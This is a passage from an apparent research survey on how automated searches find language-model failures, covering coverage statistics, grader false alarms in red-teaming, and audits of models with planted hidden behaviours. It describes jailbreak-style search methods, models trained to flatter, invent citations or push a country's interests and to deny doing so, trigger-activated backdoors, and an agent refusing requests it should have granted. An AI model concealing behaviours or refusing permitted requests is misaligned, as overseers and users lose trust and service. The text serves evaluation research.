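Surprise depends on what the observer already knows. Researchers had already seen Llama3-8B's failures in other small models, but Lu, Hu and Clune call them genuine discoveries for GPT-4o, whose training data ended before Llama3-8B came out. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that in science, too, a system may discover something that everyone else already knows.

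### Testing where the estimate is least certain

A tester who can list the abilities of interest has less need to judge novelty. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, a system that maps the abilities and tests the target where its score is most uncertain. A language model, o4-mini, first divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 abilities, such as factoring expressions, then wrote 8,529 problems with reference solutions. ACE uses an embedding to place each ability on the map, and reduces the map to a few dimensions.

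The program starts with the target's scores on a few abilities and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at every other point and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It then tests the ability with the greatest uncertainty, or the one whose result should most reduce uncertainty across the whole map, and repeats. In standard notation, the uncertainty at a point $z$ is the variance

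$$\sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}_z^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_z$$

The function $k$ measures how closely the scores at two points should agree. The vector $\mathbf{k}_z$ holds the values of $k$ between $z$ and each tested ability, $K$ holds the values of $k$ between each pair of tested abilities, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise in a measured score.

Suppose the program has run one noiseless test, and $k=e^{-d^2/2}$ for abilities a distance $d$ apart. The variance is then 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 from the tested ability, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, so the program tests the furthest ability next.

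The formula doesn't use the target's scores, so unless the program re-estimates $k$ from them, choosing the most uncertain ability means choosing one far from those already tested, however well or badly the target did on those. This is closely related to the novelty rewards for text, since the elliptical bonus is the square root of this variance for a suitable choice of $k$.

ACE relies on a model performing similarly on neighbouring abilities. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* found only weak support for this assumption among individual prompts. It is more plausible for ACE, where each score is an average over about 109 problems, but the average can still hide a narrow weakness.

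The method reduces the work of measuring a known list of abilities. In the full results, o3-mini was slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in geometry, and Claude was ahead in linear algebra, a difference that an overall mathematics score wouldn't show. But ACE can't choose an ability that o4-mini left off the list. In Yu and colleagues' terms, it explores "known unknowns", candidates the search can already describe but hasn't measured. Discovery means adding candidates that the search couldn't reach before. Automated Capability Discovery at least allows for this, because the model that writes its tasks isn't limited to a fixed list.

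### Estimating what a search has missed

If a fifth of the proposals are still new after 5,000, has the search covered most of what the target can do? Ecologists face a similar question when they keep finding new insect species in a forest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each distinct program behaviour to a species.

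The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma ciphers. Suppose a fixed prompt writer produces 200 independent prompts, and a tester sorts them into 60 kinds of task. If 20 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next prompt belongs to a new kind is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{20}{200}=10\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of prompts. To see why this works, set aside one of the 200 prompts at random. Its kind is missing from the other 199 only if it appeared once, and this is true of 20 prompts out of 200.

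The result means that about 90% of the writer's future prompts will belong to kinds already seen. The search may not have found 90% of the kinds, because the other 10% of prompts could come from 20 kinds that each make up 0.5% of all prompts, or from 10,000 much rarer ones.

Böhme calls these two quantities sample coverage and species coverage. Estimating species coverage requires estimating the total number of kinds. A common estimate, due to the statistician Anne Chao, adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number seen, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If 10 kinds in the example appeared twice, the estimated total is 60 + 20 = 80, so the search has found about 75% of all kinds. Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the total, so the true share may be smaller.

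Small samples make even the Good–Turing estimate unreliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for independent samples: with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence, this allows an error of up to 36 percentage points for 200 prompts and 7 points for 5,000. The actual error is usually much smaller, but a tester would need about 257,000 prompts to guarantee an error of at most one point.

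The estimate is useful even when a search finds no failure. If the tester would count any dangerous reply as a new kind, the chance that the next prompt draws the first dangerous reply is at most the chance that it draws a new kind. In the example, 200 harmless replies would give an estimated upper limit of about 10%. That is weak assurance, but more informative than reporting only that the search found nothing.

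### When the search adapts

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent prompts from a source that doesn't change. Automated Capability Discovery breaks both conditions, because the writer sees earlier tasks and tries to produce different ones. Its 20% acceptance rate therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would give the target a new kind of task. If instructing the writer to produce different tasks works, the rate should stay higher than it would under independent sampling.

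The archive alone can't supply the right count either, because it holds only tasks that passed as new. Every task appears in it once, so the formula would give a 100% chance of a new task no matter how long the search had run. To use the estimate, the program would have to keep the rejected proposals and match each one to a task already in the archive.

Training the writer can cause the opposite error. If a writer has collapsed onto three templates and uses each hundreds of times, no template appears only once, so the estimated chance of something new is zero. That estimate is roughly correct for this writer, but the target may have many weaknesses that the writer no longer reaches.

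Fuzzing programs adapt too, since they build new inputs from earlier ones that worked. The chance of finding a particular error therefore increases as the search goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and propose estimators that account for it. In Böhme's earlier experiments, which fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the ordinary estimators still did reasonably well, and their bias shrank as the number of tests grew. This result may not carry over to a prompt writer trained by reinforcement learning, which may change more drastically than a fuzzer.

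A tester can avoid the problem by pausing training from time to time and drawing a fresh sample from the frozen writer, using the same instructions each time. The estimate is then valid for that version of the writer, though not for later versions or for real users.

### How finely to count

Any estimate of coverage also depends on what counts as a different task. If 48 + 27 and 61 + 35 count as different tasks, almost every sum is new and the search will never look complete. If all arithmetic counts as one task, a single prompt covers it.

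Three shorter GPT-4o runs of 500 proposals, with different random seeds, produced roughly the same overall spread of tasks. The broad areas therefore seem to emerge within the first tenth of a full run, although GPT-4o kept accepting individual tasks as new until the end. Agreement between the runs doesn't show that the set of areas is complete, because all three used the same writer and would share its omissions.

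The clusters also hide rare kinds of task. Lu, Hu and Clune set the minimum cluster size to 16, so a weakness that appears in only three tasks can't form its own cluster.

A search can keep finding new failures without finding a new kind of failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search through 25,691 rewordings of 241 multiple-choice questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly. Earlier work had identified six families of rewording that caused errors, and the generator had no instruction to stay within them. The search was better at finding individual rewordings that made the model fail, but it found no new family that worked across questions. Counting new individual failures would have made the search look much more productive than counting new families.

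### Deciding when to stop

*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) considers stopping a search when it finds new things too slowly, for example when fewer than 10 new parts of a program run in 15 minutes. A search for tasks can similarly stop when each new task costs too much. At 9 cents a proposal and an acceptance rate of 20%, each new task at the end of the GPT-4o run cost about 45 cents, compared with an average of 34 cents over the whole run. If a new task was worth 34 cents, it was probably worth 45, so there was no strong reason to end the run at 5,000.

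A stopping rule based only on the Good–Turing estimate may end a search too early, because the estimate varies so much in small samples. If the first ten prompts happen to fall into two kinds, five in each, the estimated chance of a new kind is already zero. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) gives the same warning about a different kind of repeated search.

The estimate can also help a tester decide which prompt writer to use next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts it to several sources by dividing the number of interesting items seen exactly once from each source by the number of requests to that source. Suppose one prompt writer has produced 300 prompts and revealed six kinds of failure exactly once, while another has produced 100 prompts and revealed five. The estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of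 failure is 2% for the first writer and 5% for the second, so the next prompts should come from the second.

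## Whether a reported find is a real gap

These estimates count whatever a search reports, so they can be no more reliable than the individual finds. A find is a real gap only if the task is valid, the grade is correct, the result is repeatable, and earlier finds and tests don't already cover it. Suppose a search reports that the target fails a question about where the Australian parliament met in 1920. If the question left out the country, it has no single right answer. If the target said Melbourne and the scoring program listed Canberra as the answer, the grade was wrong, because Melbourne is correct. If the target answers correctly in 99 of the next 100 attempts, the search found a rare error. And if a public benchmark already contains the question, the failure may be real but isn't new.

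### Valid tasks

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) asked people recruited online to check the tasks GPT-4o had written for itself. Participants read each task's description and instructions and GPT-4o's submission, then judged whether the task was valid, how difficult it was and whether the submission was correct. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid.

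That is a good rate for tasks written by a program, but models tend to fail broken tasks, and testers pick out failures. At this rate, about 104 of the 1,330 tasks in the archive would be invalid. If GPT-4o failed half of those, invalid tasks would account for more than a third of its roughly 140 failures.

Two of the examples that Lu and colleagues printed have faults of this kind. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the word order of a sentence ending in "the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which the paper presents as a puzzling failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the steps literally would find no "dog" to replace and would produce exactly the same output as GPT-4o.

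The other example was supposed to be a surprising success. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view is a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top, so it is 7 units tall, while the side view is 5 units tall. No solid has both views, yet GPT-4o described one and got credit for spatial reasoning.

A person can easily miss the fault when reading such a task. It is safer to have someone solve the task before seeing the target's answer, and to run the scoring program on one right and one wrong answer.

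### Correct grades

The same survey compared the automatic grades with people's and found an F1 score of 0.86. With success as the positive result, F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of submissions that both the automatic grader and the people passed, $FP$ the number that only the automatic grader passed, and $FN$ the number that only the people passed. Agreement was lower on tasks that participants rated very difficult. The automatic grader also leaned slightly towards passing, so it was more likely to credit GPT-4o with an ability it lacked than to invent a failure.

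The F1 formula leaves out submissions that both sides failed, so F1 alone is a poor guide to whether the listed failures are genuine. Suppose an F1 of 0.86 held for the whole archive, with about 1,190 passes and 140 failures. The 140 failures could all be genuine, if 292 of the passes were wrong, or all be grading errors, if 187 of the passes were wrong.

Agreement between graders can also look better than it is. *AdversaBench* (2026), which has several judge models confirm each failure, reports high raw agreement but a Cohen's kappa near zero.

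 Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If two judges each label a random 95% of replies as failures, they agree 90.5% of the time and their kappa is zero.

The same paper reports that prompts found against a model with 8 billion parameters also worked on one with 70 billion. Such transfer can indicate a general weakness, but it may also occur because both models write the same kind of reply that misleads the judges.

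### Rare failures and false alarms

Even an accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms when true failures are rare. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts, of which 50 expose true failures. The grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It reports 45 true failures and 199 false alarms, so only 18% of its 244 finds are real. In general, the share of finds that are real, called the precision, is

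$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of prompts that expose true failures, $s$ is the share of those that the grader catches, and $f$ is its false-alarm rate on the rest.

| Grading of the 10,000 prompts | True failures reported | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, 2% false alarms | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| One grader, 5% false alarms | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| One grader, 0.2% false alarms | 45 | 20 | 69% |
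| Two graders must agree, 2% false alarms each | 41 | 4 | 91% |

The last row assumes that the two graders make independent errors. If they make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing.

Training a prompt writer on the grader's verdicts makes this problem worse, because a false alarm gets the same reward as a true failure. In the first row, 82% of the rewarded prompts are grading errors, so the first updates would mostly train the writer to produce more of them. A novelty reward then moves the writer towards unusual prompts, which may draw replies unlike any in the grader's training data. If this raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%, the number of reported finds more than doubles and the search appears to be improving, even though it has found no more true failures.

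*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how graders perform on the output of such searches. The team ran five attack methods on four open-weight models and kept the replies that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, they judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The percentages printed beside the counts are swapped, but the counts fit the paper's statement that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises. If the counts are right, 78% of the flagged replies were false alarms, even though the labellers counted any attempt to comply as harmful, whether or not its content would work.

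On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was hard because the first grader's selection had already removed most of the easy harmless replies, such as plain refusals. But a tester who wants to verify a search's finds has to grade the same kind of replies that remained after this selection.

A search can exploit a grader's errors without training on the grader. One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the reply that the grader rates most harmful. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ harmless replies is $1-0.999^N$, which is 63% for 1,000 replies and over 99.99% for 10,000. The paper found that this method benefited disproportionately from false alarms.

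It recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision, and collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour. The precision has to be measured using human labels on the search's own output, because the graders had looked reliable on ordinary test sets. Asking the grader a narrower question can also help. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the assigned goal, most of the apparent successes disappeared.

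Another possible remedy is to train on more than one reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single reward function with a distribution over several, partly because optimising too hard against one imperfect reward model makes a model's output worse. A prompt that exploits a quirk of one reward function would then earn less on average than a prompt that scores well on all of them.

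### The 196 prompts for LLaMA-2

Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA-2-7b-chat. The model's official evaluation, which used the same classifier on a fixed set of prompts, had found no toxic replies.

The paper and its appendix contain 14 different examples, which the classifier rated as 51% to 99% likely to be toxic. In 13 of them, the model politely objects to the question. When asked how many dogs can be in a litter, it said the question made no sense because dogs can't produce offspring, and answered zero. The classifier rated this reply 67% likely to be toxic. A reply that cats can't be friends with people because they aren't sentient got 99%, and a justified refusal got 97%. In the remaining example, the model goes along with a garbled prompt about pets that mistake their owner for a dog. Perhaps the closest to an offensive remark is the claim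 that a Chinese cook has no personal life, which the model gives as its reason for not answering.

The target's standing instructions explain much of this. If a question makes no sense or isn't factually coherent, the target is supposed to explain why instead of answering. The classifier was trained on subtle hate speech, so it may have reacted to statements that some group, such as children, is incapable of something.

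These replies reveal a different failure from the one reported. LLaMA-2 rejected reasonable questions as incoherent and made false statements in the process. Dogs do have litters, children can help their parents, and college football exists. A search for unhelpful or false answers could have counted many of these replies as finds, but as evidence of toxic language, nearly all of them are grading errors.

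We can't tell from the 14 examples what the other 182 replies contain. The researchers selected the examples, and if they chose the most convincing ones, the rest are probably no more toxic. They probably didn't leave out worse replies to avoid offending readers, since the same appendix prints crude sexual replies from Dolly. But the examples aren't a random sample, and even a random sample of 14 with no toxic replies would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 36 toxic replies among the 196.

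The total number of finds also doesn't show that any of the replies were toxic. The experiment used the same set-up as those on GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, for which the paper gives a figure of 40,000 prompts. If this experiment also produced 40,000, the finds make up 0.49% of them. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 200 harmless replies would report about the same number of finds even if the model never wrote anything toxic.

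The same 0.49% rate weakens a comparison with human testers. Sixteen people tried 100 prompts in all, and the classifier rated none of the replies above 50%. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that automatic search is strong. But at that rate, 100 prompts would have a 61% chance of producing no flags.

The appendix does check one grader, but only the classifier from the Dolly experiment, on Dolly's replies. That classifier labelled 44.5% of the replies toxic. GPT-4 labelled only 53% of those toxic (23.6% of all replies), even though its instructions defined toxic text broadly, as anything that could make anyone uncomfortable. The appendix gives the classifier's precision as 0.71, but in its own table of verdicts, that figure is the proportion of replies GPT-4 labelled non-toxic that the classifier also labelled non-toxic. The classifier's scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those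 of two other toxicity classifiers, but this could happen even if all three made the same mistakes.

### Repeatable results

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a large search will find some failures that happened by chance. If a target model gets each of 1,000 easy questions wrong 2% of the time, asking each question once will produce about 20 failures. Asking those 20 questions again will produce 0.4 failures on average. A tester therefore needs to rerun each find and count only the reruns.

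Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, removed an airline customer-service agent's tool for cancelling reservations and compared the broken agent with the intact one on seven tasks that involve the tool. In single runs, the intact agent passed three tasks and the broken agent none, a drop of 43 percentage points. Yadav then ran each task three more times. The intact agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task. Two of its three original passes therefore did not recur, and the drop shrank to 14 points. The broken agent still passed none, so the fault was real, but the first estimate of its effect was three times too large.

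A real failure can occur in only some attempts. One that happens in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten reruns, yet it would affect about 100,000 people if a million each asked the question once. Reporting the failure rate and the number of attempts is therefore more useful than labelling the find repeatable or not. Rerunning the prompt with small changes also helps show whether the failure depends on the exact wording.

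### Finds that nobody had made before

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports checks on whether finds were correctly graded, repeatable and new. The team searched GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for six kinds of failure, including cheating on a stated measure of success and disclosing private data. Their program rewrites seed prompts by evolutionary search and requires a minimum level of diversity, but it doesn't train a prompt writer. Experts audited a sample of the finds for false alarms. The team also tried to reproduce the failures in independent trials, and checked their novelty by comparing them with the seeds, public benchmarks and known families of attack.

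The search produced 47 validated failures, 12 of which the team counted as novel. Three human experts with the same number of queries found 12 failures in all. Without the diversity requirement, the search still found 39 failures, but only 6 were novel. The requirement therefore affected the number of novel failures much more than the total, though the novelty ratings depend on what the raters knew. The categories are also generous. For example, the one for disclosing private data includes realistic personal details that the model invented.

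No comparison can prove that a find is new. The web search by Lu and colleagues, for example, missed the logic puzzle from 1962. A tester may care less about whether a find is new than about whether it is useful, and the retraining test that He and colleagues ran on PIPETTE measures usefulness more directly.

### Models with planted behaviours

Checking each reported find can expose false alarms, but it can't show what a search missed, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's gaps. To measure misses, researchers can train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour and count how often a search fails to find it.

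In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The team also used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour when asked.

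The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a classifier judged any of the guesses correct. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Some tools make the model continue raw text, write the user's side of the conversation, or start its reply with given words.

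| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tools, with inputs from the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with varied inputs from a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply with given words, with varied inputs from a second model | 51.6% |

The tools helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs for them. This is encouraging for searches that seek variety, but the number of inputs may also have mattered. The second model made sure that the target received many inputs, whereas investigators working alone never used the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The gains came mostly on models trained on documents. The hardest type was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On those models, the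 average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The choice of seeds also mattered. One tool gave the investigator summaries of conversations that an automated auditor called Petri had developed from 106 standard seed instructions. With these summaries, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. The seeds mainly concerned high-stakes sabotage, and investigators spent much of their effort following up leads from the summaries.

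Investigators sometimes elicited a behaviour without identifying it. One model was planted with a tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. A prompt search can likewise miss a behaviour it has elicited if its grader has no category for it.

AuditBench counts an investigator as successful if any one of its ten guesses is right, so it measures misses but not false alarms. An investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without questioning the target, though this investigator did not know the list. A guess scored as wrong may also describe a real problem that Llama had before the training.

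One way to count false alarms is to test a method on a model with no planted behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) includes such a control among its fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Anything a method reports about the control is either a false alarm or a quirk of the original model. Most of the other models show their planted behaviour only after a trigger, such as a rare token that makes the model reply in French. Triggers like these would be very hard for a trained prompt writer to find, because a prompt that comes close to the right token usually gets no more reward than any other.

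No published study seems to have tested, on models with planted behaviours, a prompt writer trained with a novelty reward. The prompt writers that Li and colleagues trained start from a description of the behaviour to elicit, which a prompt writer would not be given in this kind of test.

Yadav's experiment is the nearest equivalent, though Yadav used no reinforcement learning and planted the faults in an agent's instructions and tools rather than in a model. A language model wrote 90 test scenarios for the airline agent, with a routine case, an edge case and a harmless but awkward case for each of 30 requirements. Yadav then introduced seven faults one at a time, and counted a fault as detected if the pass rate over all the scenarios showed a statistically clear drop of more than 10 percentage points. The scenarios detected one of the seven faults.

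Much of the problem came from averaging the results over all 90 scenarios. Only 12 of them involved the cancellation tool, and the intact agent passed 8 of those, so removing the tool could lower the overall pass rate by at most 8/90, or 9 points. On those 12 scenarios alone, the pass rate fell by 67 points, so the scenarios had detected the fault.

Variety helped detect one of the seven faults, an inverted rule that made the agent hand every customer to a human. Sets of 30 routine scenarios detected none of the faults. Mixed sets of the same size detected the inverted rule in 5 of 20 random draws, but detected the other six faults in only 1 of 120 trials.

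### What planted behaviours leave open

Success at finding planted behaviours doesn't translate into a success rate for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal workings, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge diffusely from ordinary training. But they also trained their models to hide the planted behaviours, which would make them harder to find. Models haven't been trained to hide most natural failures, such as arithmetic errors. The method of planting alone also made a large difference to the results.

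People also have to think of a behaviour before they can plant it. All 14 behaviours in AuditBench fit into a short description. Most are tendencies in how a model treats people or subjects, rather than the kind of gaps in ability that Automated Capability Discovery looks for. A search could find all 14 and still miss a weakness that nobody has described.

A planted fault may not make an agent perform worse. When Yadav deleted a rule about cancellations within 24 hours, the agent did 31 percentage points better on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved the rule. The intact agent had applied the rule too strictly and refused requests it should have granted.
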